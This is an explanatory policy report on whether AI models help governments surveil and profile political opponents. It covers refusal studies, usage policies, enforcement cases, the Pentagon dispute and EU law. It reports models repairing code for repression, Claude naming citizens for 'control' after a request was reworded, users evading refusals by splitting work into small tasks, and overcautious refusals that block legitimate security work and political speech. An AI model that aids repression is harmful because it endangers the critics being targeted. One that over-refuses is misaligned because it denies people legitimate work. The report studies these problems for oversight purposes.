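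Even a rough ranking shows how much the choice of model matters. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came within a point of the top, so neither Chinese origin nor open release makes a model compliant. But a government needs only one model that is good enough for the job and will comply, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is capable and free to download.

Newer models do not always refuse more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5. It was also somewhat more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. These findings cover misuse of all kinds and may not hold for surveillance in particular, but an official who asks for help with surveillance may well claim, perhaps truthfully, to be authorised.

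### Why ChatGPT helped with 33 of 55 requests

Hussain found that between March and May 2026, ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests (60%). Hall, by contrast, had found that GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request.

Much of the difference probably comes from the requests. The authoritarian purpose of Hall's direct requests was clear, whereas Hussain's set included ordinary technical tasks, such as designing a face recognition system for many cameras or monitoring the drivers of a vehicle fleet. ChatGPT helped with six of the seven requests about physical surveillance equipment but only four of the 11 about disinformation and censorship, so how compliant it appears depends on which kinds of request a researcher tests.

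ChatGPT also helped with two less ordinary requests, which few people would have an innocent reason to make. One was for a hidden listening network for an apartment. The other was for an automated system that would watch journalists and activists and produce a daily briefing with recommended action against each person.

The two studies may also have tested different models. Hussain used the free ChatGPT website without logging in, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which version those visitors get, so it could well have been weaker than GPT-5.4. Hussain sent each request in this form only once, so some answers might have differed on another try, while Hall used a setting that makes a model's answers largely repeatable. The studies also had different scoring rules, so an answer that objected to a request but still contained useful guidance could count as resistance for Hall and as help for Hussain.

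Hussain and Vincent revised their requests after seeing how ChatGPT responded to early versions, and they warn that the rate applies to their set of requests, not to ChatGPT in general. They also asked for either one-paragraph answers or code so that the results would be easy to compare. A one-paragraph answer can name the parts of a surveillance system but doesn't give enough detail to build one.

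Hussain accepts that most of the information in such an answer is probably available elsewhere, and did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search. A chatbot may still help by gathering scattered information, fitting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions. That help might matter to a government with few technical staff, but would make little difference to a skilled surveillance engineer.

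### Removing the ambiguous requests

Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach to Hussain in *SocialHarmBench*, leaving out requests that could plausibly be innocent. Of their 585 prompts, 98 are about surveillance. An automatic classifier judged whether each answer fulfilled the harmful request.

| Model | Harmful surveillance requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% |
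| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the last three are small. Claude Sonnet 4 still fulfilled a larger share of requests about surveillance than about any of the other six subjects, and it fulfilled none about human rights violations or political manipulation. The classifier checked only whether a request was fulfilled, so a small model's useless attempt to help would count the same as a refusal. Refusals may therefore be less common than the table suggests.

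Llama 3.1 8B, which appeared in the code of the Chinese protest-monitoring tool Qianyue, failed to fulfil three quarters of the openly harmful requests. That would have been little protection against Qianyue, because such a tool can send the model a post and ask what it is about without mentioning the police. Hussain, and separately Pandey and colleagues, found that deliberate attempts to get around refusals obtained more help, so results for plain requests understate what a determined user can get.

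### One victim or a whole society

Martorell and colleagues tested whether models respond to the amount of power at stake. They wrote 576 requests, none specifically about surveillance, in which a user wants to gain power, take it from someone, or do both. Each request states a goal but no means, so a refusal can't be a response to the method. Another 192 requests shifted no power but touched on other things that models tend to refuse. The researchers sent both sets to 24 models, half from the United States and half from China.

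On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without reducing anyone else's, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone else's power, and 23.6% of requests to take someone else's power for oneself. The refusal rate for these power grabs rose from 13.8% when the victim was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The rate didn't rise this way for requests that shifted no power, so the number of people involved doesn't explain the increase by itself.

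Even against a society, the models helped more often than they refused. An official looking for opponents seldom needs help against a society, because most of the work concerns one account, one message or one batch of posts, where refusal was rarest. But the test is a fairly distant proxy for this work. Its scenarios range from markets and media to fiction, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning. With reasoning on, some models might have detected more.

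Refusal rates also varied by model, from 1.3% to 35.2% of all requests. Models that refused many requests for help with power grabs tended to refuse many of the other requests too. A model with a high refusal rate may therefore be cautious in general rather than good at recognising abuse of power.

### Repairs to software built for repression

At the hardest level of Hall's test, the model receives code that openly serves a repressive purpose, with a small request that is harmless in itself, such as to fix a bug. This level is the closest to how programmers use these models at work, as when a user had ChatGPT debug Qianyue's code. All five models made nearly all of the requested changes, and Claude and GPT made only slightly fewer than the others.

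GPT-5.4 repaired the database of a social credit system without questioning the system's purpose. It also added a rate limit to a program that flagged criticism of government officials. Claude Opus 4.6 added record-keeping to code that gave worse answers to people it classed as critics of a company. But in one case Opus 4.6 raised "a significant concern" while making the change, and in another it declined to improve code for identifying political dissidents and targeting them for disruption.

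Hall concludes that models currently cannot evaluate the systems they contribute to, but the exceptions suggest a different explanation. Opus 4.6 evidently could tell what some of the code was for, and the scenarios were not subtle. The models may understand the system well enough but judge only the requested edit, which is harmless in itself, because they learned in training to judge what the user asks for. Asking each model afterwards to describe the software's purpose would help show which explanation is right. If the models describe it correctly, developers need to change how the models act on what they understand, rather than only improve their comprehension.

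### The same request from a pollster and a police officer

Profiling can be divided into tasks that each look harmless. An official who wants a list of people who oppose a dam needs somebody to translate comments, sort them by attitude, and note which accounts post most. A newspaper covering the dispute would want the same work done, and so might the company building the dam, which has to answer objections before it gets a permit.

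| Task | An ordinary reason for it | Its use against opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Sort posts by attitude to a policy | A pollster measures public opinion | Find the critics |
| Work out who runs an account | A journalist investigates a fake charity | Unmask a dissident |
| Map who communicates with whom | A bank looks for a fraud ring | Find a movement's organisers |
| Predict who will respond to an appeal | An advertiser chooses an audience | Guess who will join a protest |

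Hussain makes the same point about methods useful to both fraud investigators and secret police, and argues that a yes-or-no compliance score can't capture it. Refusals also did little to hinder the earlier experiments, in which researchers had models guess people's political party and identify anonymous interviewees.

If malicious requests are rare, a model that tries to refuse only those can end up refusing mostly legitimate ones, just as police who search a population for organisers can end up flagging mostly people who aren't organisers. Suppose that a million people ask a model to sort posts by political attitude, and 100 of them work for a security service that wants to find dissidents. If the model correctly refuses 90 of the 100 and wrongly refuses 1% of everybody else, it turns away 90 security officers and 9,999 pollsters, students and journalists, so more than 99% of its refusals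 are mistakes.

Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask for a list of dissidents to arrest, so a model can refuse all such requests and turn away almost no legitimate users. This is probably why the best models refuse direct requests so reliably. It also suggests that they won't be as reliable on the ordinary tasks that make up most of the work of profiling opponents, since those tasks can also have innocent purposes.

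More context would help, since a single post contains no evidence of why somebody wants it sorted, while an agent that works inside a police system for a week, reading the files and orders, may have plenty. But Hall's results with code suggest that having the evidence is not enough to make a model act on it.

### Refusals that reach the wrong people

Broad refusals can hurt the people they are supposed to protect, including critics of governments that punish criticism. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked models to write flyers and poems critical of various governments. The models refused 14% of requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones.

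Some refusals cited local law, and some gave no explanation. In an answer quoted by the Oversight Board, Claude Opus 4 listed several concerns about political material for protests, including that others might use it in "ways I cannot predict or control". That concern applies at least as well to a social credit database, but the political use can be harder to detect there, because a programmer can ask for a repair without mentioning the police, while a request for a protest flyer has to mention the protest.

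A test of only harmful requests can't show whether a model also refuses legitimate ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Live in the Future argues from Hall's results that the models that resist most have become less useful for legitimate work. But Hall's scenarios contain no legitimate work, and many of the capability scores the post compares with resistance are its own estimates.

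If a model refuses to help a security service, the service can switch to another, as the AI platform Hugging Face did in July 2026. Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse an attack on its own systems, but their safeguards blocked the work. The evidence consisted of real attack code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model.

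Developers can measure both kinds of mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes about 2,600 simulated sessions in which another model probed its behaviour. One score, "Undermining liberal democracy", covers willing help with politically motivated government surveillance, among other things. Anthropic says Hall's test inspired this score. Another score counts refusals of requests that are unlikely to do harm. Opus 4.8 refused fewer of these than its predecessor, and Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that it also improved on the democracy score. If so, a developer can reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other, at least across the wide mix of subjects these scores cover.

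Free Systems also announced that Anthropic uses the test to train its models, but the system card describes only its use in evaluation. The difference matters because Hall published the original scenarios, and a model trained on them could learn to recognise them without learning to resist other requests. Hall wants future scenarios kept secret for this reason. Anthropic also has its own multi-message tests on tracking and surveillance, which it updated for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats.

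### Should a model judge what its work is for?

Hall gives arguments for and against having models judge the purpose of the work they are asked to do. The argument for it is that models are taking over more and more work, and if they do a government's work without regard to its purpose, anyone who controls the government can use them for anything. On this view, developers should measure how readily models help with repression and train them not to.

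Models also replace some of the staff who might object to the work or expose it, as a former captain exposed CONUS Intel. Hall's finding about code is troubling because a human programmer asked to repair a database of dissidents would know what it was, and some would refuse.

Others may regard a model as an ordinary tool whose users are responsible for what they do with it. Hall gives the example of an official who asks for help to "optimize citizen engagement scoring". That could describe a survey of how residents use public services or a scheme to punish the disloyal, and the model often lacks the information to tell which. If it refuses everything that might be misused, it becomes useless to the many public bodies with legitimate work. Elections, courts and laws already exist to determine what a government may do, and a private company that trained its models to overrule them would be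 making that decision itself.

How convincing this argument is depends on the government. Where courts are independent and voters can remove their rulers, a company has a weak claim to know better than the courts and voters. In Xinjiang, there was no election or independent court that a refusal would have overridden. A developer could try to train models to treat governments differently, but it would then have to decide which governments deserve help. Martorell and colleagues found signs that models already treat countries unequally. The models refused less often when asked to help others take power from the United States than when American users asked for help taking power from others, although the differences were small. Nobody appears to have chosen this pattern, which was found in models from both American and Chinese developers.

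Hall looks for a position between the two. Models should be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and laws, contracts and democratic institutions should determine what they do about it. This separates the question of what a model can recognise from the question of how it should respond, which the debate often treats as one. A model that notices it is repairing a list of dissidents could refuse, warn the user, or ask for a reason, and only refusing overrules anybody. A warning might matter to a contractor's junior programmer who doesn't know what the list is for, though it wouldn't stop an official who does.

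The value of a refusal also depends on what the user can do next. A refusal did not stop the operation against Takaichi, which had a large staff. It could delay a county police office with one programmer by weeks, or might lead it to give up, but this will happen less often as capable models that rarely refuse become easier to run. Training also cannot restrain the people who control the model. In Free Systems, Hall accepts that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards, and argues that limits on such people have to come from outside the model.

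## Company rules and how they are enforced

A user who talks a model out of refusing can still lose access to it. Companies that run models on their own servers publish usage policies, look for customers who break them and close their accounts. Anthropic's revised *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November and OpenAI's revised *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI forbid

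For ordinary customers, the two policies rule out most of the work of finding political opponents.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor people | No tracking of someone's online activities, communications or associations without consent | No monitoring or profiling of people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation |
| Infer political views | No inferring of political opinions from biometric data | No "inferring sensitive attributes" of individuals |
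| Unmask a critic | No identifying of pseudonymous people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them | No separate rule |
| Rank people | No scoring of trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent, and no predictive policing | No social scoring, and no predicting of crime "based solely" on traits or profiling |
| Censor | No picking out of content to censor for a government | No separate rule |

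OpenAI's general bans on compromising privacy and interfering with human rights could apply where it has no separate rule. Anthropic's ban on tracking extends to "analysis of previously collected data", so it applies even if a police force only searches existing records. The ban also covers monitoring in ordinary police investigations, such as a search for a kidnapper.

Anthropic's main policy has no explicit rule against inferring political views from someone's writing, although its bans on tracking people and compiling dossiers would often cover it. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* comes closer to an explicit rule by telling customers not to have agents build profiles based on people's "sensitive characteristics", or monitor what people do online without notice or consent.

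Anthropic's rule on unmasking depends on the user's purpose, which can be hard for both the company and the model to determine. OpenAI's rule on predicting crime covers only predictions based "solely" on traits, so an officer could add an old arrest to a profile and claim that the rule no longer applies. OpenAI's broader ban on profiling would still apply.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI bans all use of its models in immigration decisions. Anthropic allows a model to recommend someone's immigration status if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the individual is told that AI was involved. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes actions in migration. In the American visa cases, an official could have followed Anthropic's rule while relying on a list that analysts had compiled by hand. But the official would have had to tell the people affected that AI was used, whereas Rubio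 would not explain how the government found them.

Anthropic and OpenAI now have different rules on political campaigns. In August 2025 Anthropic still prohibited voter and campaign targeting. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new policy has dropped the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. OpenAI still forbids customers to use its tools to decide which voter should receive which campaign message. Campaigns have a legitimate interest in knowing who might vote for them, but a party that wins power could use the same list to identify people who did not support it.

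### Other companies and open-weight licences

The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI barred tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but let Google make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm. Two months later, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. The January 2025 policy of xAI, which makes Grok, was much shorter. It barred violating a person's privacy but had no separate rule on surveillance.

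Meta's rules for its open-weight Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, prohibited espionage and military use. They also prohibited inferring private or sensitive information about people unless the user had a legal right to do so, which a government can give itself by changing the law. Meta had already made an exception to its Llama rules for US national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024.

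Many other open-weight models come with no such rules. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it "without restriction". The licences of some earlier DeepSeek models had banned military use. Alibaba released most versions of Qwen2.5 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also allows use for any purpose, and the French company Mistral chose the same licence for Mistral 7B. The licence of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, added only that very large commercial services must display the model's name.

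The Chinese "cyber special operations" team said it had tried two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. If it did, using them against dissidents probably didn't break their licence terms. A stricter licence would have made little difference, because DeepSeek and Alibaba couldn't have seen what the team was doing and are unlikely to sue the Chinese police.

### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic may sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers if Anthropic considers the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires its approval for any national security, police or intelligence use and can exempt approved partners from some of its other rules. The published bans therefore apply in full to a police officer with an ordinary account, while an agency with far more data can negotiate its own terms.

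In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, which it defines to include "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". The definition also includes inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using them to disadvantage those people, and retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights. "Domestic" covers everyone within a government's jurisdiction, so the rule would protect a foreign student in Boston as well as an American citizen.

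This rule describes the abuses in earlier cases fairly well, but it is narrower than OpenAI's rule for ordinary customers, who may not infer sensitive attributes at all. An approved agency could apparently infer someone's politics as long as it did not use the result against them, and OpenAI would find it hard to check how the result was used. Much also depends on the word "unauthorized", since a government can authorise its own programmes. The ban on domestic surveillance doesn't protect exiles from the government they fled, although OpenAI separately rules out helping with gross human rights violations and prefers democratic partners.

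### What the companies tell the models

The companies write usage policies for their customers. They also publish documents that describe how the models should behave, and use these documents in training.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. People who seized power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Claude must never do. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether the power was gained by a fair process, whether elections, courts or similar checks constrain it, and whether its holder acts openly.

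Anthropic's constitution for Claude has an absolute rule against helping anyone take over a society. That rule does not apply to a local police office that wants a list of likely petitioners, so Claude has to use its judgement. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and models built for specialised purposes may follow different instructions.

OpenAI's Model Spec is less detailed on this point. Since September 2025 it has listed persecution and mass surveillance among the harms that OpenAI's models should never be used to facilitate. It also rules out uses that erode participation in civic processes. Training a model on such a document makes some behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it, and the measured refusal rates show how much still depends on the wording of a request.

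### From a suspicious account to a ban

Enforcement at the large companies usually follows five steps.

1. Detect: software or staff notice signs of a prohibited use, or someone outside sends a tip.
2. Investigate: staff read the activity, look for linked accounts and try to work out who is behind them.
3. Act: the company warns the user, restricts the account or closes it.
4. Share: the company passes details to other companies and sometimes to the authorities, and may publish the case.
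5. Adjust: engineers use the case to improve detection and train later models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of how enforcement works against state surveillance. It covers operations that the company disrupted between January and July.

| User | What the user did with Claude | Stage when Anthropic intervened |
|---|---|---|
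| S2T, a commercial surveillance company | Sorted social media users by location, group and political leaning | Pilot |
| Chinese police and state security offices | Wrote daily briefings on critics and profiled activists abroad | Routine use |
| A Chinese religious affairs intelligence desk | Compiled dossiers on clergy, Tibetans and Falun Gong members | Routine use |
| Two linked Iranian units | Built surveillance tools and picked out 39 opposition accounts | Some tools in use |
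| A consultant for Mali's intelligence service | Built a system for intercepting communications | Client could run it without Claude |

S2T's platform was the simplest of these. The user gave Claude batches of about 25 posts and had it return each writer's likely location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. Lee and colleagues tested a similar task on Debate.org and Reddit, but S2T's user applied it to people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic does not report how accurate the results were. It banned the account in June and found no evidence that later stages of S2T's surveillance process had reached real targets.

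In China, a police academy student asked Claude to turn material into a weekly "stability maintenance" report. Claude refused, but after the student changed the request, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control". This could mean intercepting their petitions, questioning them coercively or watching their movements. A state security bureau used Claude every day for briefings on dissidents and wrote a manual so that other staff could do the same. The bureau also asked Claude for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic acknowledges that in one of these cases Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

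The religious affairs case is the report's best evidence that a model replaced analysts, but it has gaps. According to Anthropic, a unit that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. The detailed case study describes one operator doing work that would otherwise take a team, but doesn't explain how Anthropic knows the unit's earlier size. In *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing its targets.

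Anthropic found most of these users through its own investigations, though companies also help each other. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan user who was mass-producing political posts. Identifying the person behind an account is harder. One user made this easier by revealing that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. In another case, Anthropic had only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

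OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes a similar sequence on a smaller scale. The users of one group of accounts wrote in terms typical of China's public security system and asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioning and crowds in Shanghai. They also asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but gave no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI banned the accounts, whose users had reached ChatGPT from China through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

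Another group described in that report asked for public information about Li Ying, the exile known as "Teacher Li", and for comments insulting him. Anthropic later found a Chinese police unit using Claude to track Li's X account. Nothing published shows that the two groups worked together, but neither company could have known from its own records that users of both services were targeting Li.

OpenAI's later reports concern propaganda more than surveillance. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, describes an investigation that began with a few AI-written posts and led to a fake think tank. Google has published at least one case closer to identifying opponents. In November 2025, its threat intelligence group reported that APT42, an Iranian state hacking group, had tried to use Gemini to build a tool for searching personal data with plain-language queries.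 The tool was meant to link phone numbers to their owners, track people's travel and list people with shared attributes. Google disabled the accounts.

#### How much a ban costs the user

Many users can open another account. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and the two Iranian units had 16 accounts between them.

How much a ban disrupts an official's work depends largely on how quickly the company acts. Suppose the official needs one day to replace a closed account. If the company takes 30 days to find each account, the official loses one day in 31, or about 3% of working time. If it takes two days, the official loses a third. An investigation that also uncovers linked accounts and the official's methods can be more disruptive, because the company may recognise the next account more easily.

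The number of bans is a poor measure of how well companies enforce their rules. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but these were banned for violations of all kinds. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many government users broke the rules without being caught.

Better detection also has drawbacks for other users, since a company has to monitor conversations to find the few that break its rules. A human rights group that compiles files on abusive police officers may look much like a police unit that compiles files on activists. OpenAI lets users appeal, which helps if the group can explain its work, but the group may have good reason not to give an American company the names of its sources.

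### What a company cannot see

The Mali case shows that a ban can do little once the software exists. A single consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build "Lakana 360", a platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It can identify speakers by voice, flag people who use encryption and produce a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, the dossier tool did not require a warrant. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to consider whether legal checks like this are missing, but the company doesn't specify which model did this work or whether the constitution had been part of that model's training.

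The platform used language models running on the government's own machines. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude, but the intelligence service kept the platform. The service lost only Claude's help with repairs and new features, which another model may be able to provide. Klein told Axios that other users had also moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or bans made Claude too much trouble.

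Users can also divide a job among several companies' models. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that such users may choose different models for different stages of their work. A police office could have ChatGPT translate posts, Claude write the software that stores them, and a copy of Qwen running on its own computers identify the critics. OpenAI would see the translation requests, Anthropic would see code for an ordinary database, and nobody outside the police would see the list of names.

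Dividing the work can get around the rules even when a user relies on one company. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people in Iran. It refused less consistently when the user split the work into small web development tasks over several sessions. Software that compares a customer's sessions over time could catch more of this, but only if the customer keeps using linked accounts.

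On classified networks, the customer controls most of what the company can see. OpenAI accepts in its principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in sensitive settings. It proposes that government officials with suitable access oversee the work there, with audit logs and software that detects misuse where the risk warrants it. This could work well if the overseers are independent of the agency they oversee. If they answer to the official who ordered the surveillance, the company's ban depends on the customer's promise to follow it.

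### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later demanded that Anthropic drop the contract's limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and talks over the demand failed. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. The designation restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon.

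The Pentagon saw no need for a contract to prohibit what the law and its own policies already barred. A military that builds a model into its systems also has reason to worry that the supplier may object to a lawful order in the middle of an operation. Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected institutions, not companies, should decide what a government may do. OpenAI partly accepts this argument. Its principles leave decisions about government use of AI to accountable democratic institutions, though the company still lists uses it will not support.

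Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law leaves a large gap because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine records that may be harmless on their own into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Just Security quotes this argument in criticizing the Pentagon's narrow definition of surveillance, which excludes such purchases. The contractual ban could therefore have prevented uses that the Pentagon considered lawful.

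The Pentagon's refusal to accept a clause banning mass surveillance is weak evidence that it intended to spy on Americans, because it may have objected mainly to letting a supplier interpret the clause. The refusal does show that the Pentagon was willing to lose a model already in its classified systems to avoid the restriction.

#### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It argued that the government's action was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's authority and violated the Constitution.

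In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk was unlawful. The judge found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the law. The majority found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering whether to seek further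 review.

The rulings concern different legal powers, so Anthropic's victory in San Francisco doesn't cancel the designation that the appeals court upheld. The appeals case was about whether the military must buy from Anthropic. The court did not have to decide whether the company's limits on surveillance were wise, so Anthropic could lose even if it had good reasons for them.

The designation may also deter other companies. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that the law firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A supplier that refuses a government's terms could therefore lose business well beyond the disputed contract.

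#### The eight agreements of May 2026

By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements for "lawful operational use" with eight replacement suppliers: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX had bought xAI, the maker of Grok, earlier that year.

These agreements may not allow everything that Anthropic wanted to prohibit. OpenAI, for example, says its deal bans mass domestic surveillance. How much protection that ban adds depends on whether the Pentagon's purchases of personal data count as "unauthorized or unconstrained", and on what counts as "lawful" under surveillance law. If the company can't monitor compliance and the Pentagon interprets the ban for itself, the ban would protect Americans little better than existing law does.

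Anthropic's refusal kept its model from being used on terms it rejected, but seriously hurt the company. The Pentagon still had language models in its classified systems because it could choose among several suppliers. Stricter terms would probably require the leading companies to insist on them together, or Congress to write them into law.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Companies rarely cut off services to part of a friendly government's military, but Microsoft cut off some in 2025. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli surveillance unit that was training a model on intercepted Arabic, had stored huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft ordered a review. In September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some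 of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

Microsoft reached this conclusion without looking at the recordings. It checked its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and found details that matched the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. A company may therefore be able to act against a state customer even when it can't inspect the customer's data. But Microsoft needed the journalists' reporting to know what to look for. An earlier review, completed in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms.

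Microsoft's action probably had a limited effect on the surveillance. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article, before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also continued to provide the Israeli government with cybersecurity services. The unit lost a supplier and had to move an enormous archive, but it kept the recordings and could still intercept calls.

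## What the law forbids and exempts

Microsoft could withdraw only its own services, so Unit 8200 kept its recordings. But a court or parliament can order an agency to stop a search or delete a file, even if the agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Whether existing law gives grounds for such an order depends on the country, the agency and the kind of data.

### Political opinions as protected data in Europe

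The European Union has some of the strictest rules. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, prohibits processing data that reveals someone's political opinions, with exceptions such as explicit consent. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, European data protection authorities hold that an inference about a sensitive characteristic may itself be protected data. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the prohibition covers processing that can reveal such information. A town hall that used a model to sort residents by likely party would therefore need a valid exception, even if no resident had ever stated a party preference.

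A separate directive applies to police who prevent or investigate crime. They may process data about political opinions only where this is strictly necessary and with safeguards. They also need a further ground, such as that national law permits it or that the person has clearly made the data public. The directive prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on political opinions.

Critics of a government usually publish their criticism on purpose, so the police can often rely on the exception for public data. The exception fits a model's inferences less well, because someone who posts recipes and football results has not made public the party preference that a model infers from them.

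### The AI Act's bans and the gap for text

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, and two of the bans come close to political profiling. One prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime "solely" from profiling or personality traits. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of police who predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The guidelines call for any other evidence to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so police can't get around the ban by adding a token fact. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the law means. OpenAI has a similar rule on crime prediction, but it has no comparable published explanation.

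This ban can cover predictions from text, but only predictions of crime. Going to a lawful protest is not a crime, so the ban does not cover a model that predicts who will attend one. The ban would apply more readily in a country where unauthorised protest is a crime.

The other ban covers inferring a person's political opinions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. Under the guidelines, the content of written text isn't biometric data, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban also doesn't cover sorting people by their social media activity. Police who have recorded a phone call may not use AI to infer the speaker's political opinions from the sound of the voice, but this ban doesn't stop them from using a model to infer them from the transcript.

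A third ban, on social scoring, might protect some critics better because it isn't limited to biometrics or crime. It covers systems that score people on their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. According to the European Commission, the ban doesn't cover police scoring that uses relevant data to fight crime and has proportionate consequences.

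| Use of AI by a public body in the EU | Position under the AI Act's bans |
|---|---|
| Infer political views from someone's voice | Banned |
| Infer political views from a transcript | Outside the biometric ban |
| Predict crime from a person's profile alone | Banned |
| Predict who will attend a lawful protest | Outside the ban on crime prediction |
| Move critics down a housing list because of their posts | Probably banned as social scoring |
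| Any of these, solely for national security | The Act does not apply |

A use that escapes these bans may still break the data protection rules, which the AI Act leaves in force.

### National security and the delayed duties

The AI Act's exclusion for national security depends on what a system is used for, not on who runs it. It can cover a private company working for an intelligence agency, but not police who use the same system for ordinary law enforcement. A product sold for both purposes must comply with the Act. The GDPR also excludes national security.

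The Court of Justice describes national security as protecting the essential functions of the state, including against activities that could seriously destabilise it. It has ruled that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking the term. But a government could describe a protest movement as destabilising, and people would have to find out about the system before they could challenge that description. Harrison and Wisniak consider "national security" so broad and poorly defined that it could be used to avoid accountability.

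The AI Act also places duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many police tools for assessing whether someone will offend. For example, trained people with the authority to overrule the system must oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an explanation by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. The European Union justified the delay by citing late technical standards and national authorities that did not yet exist.

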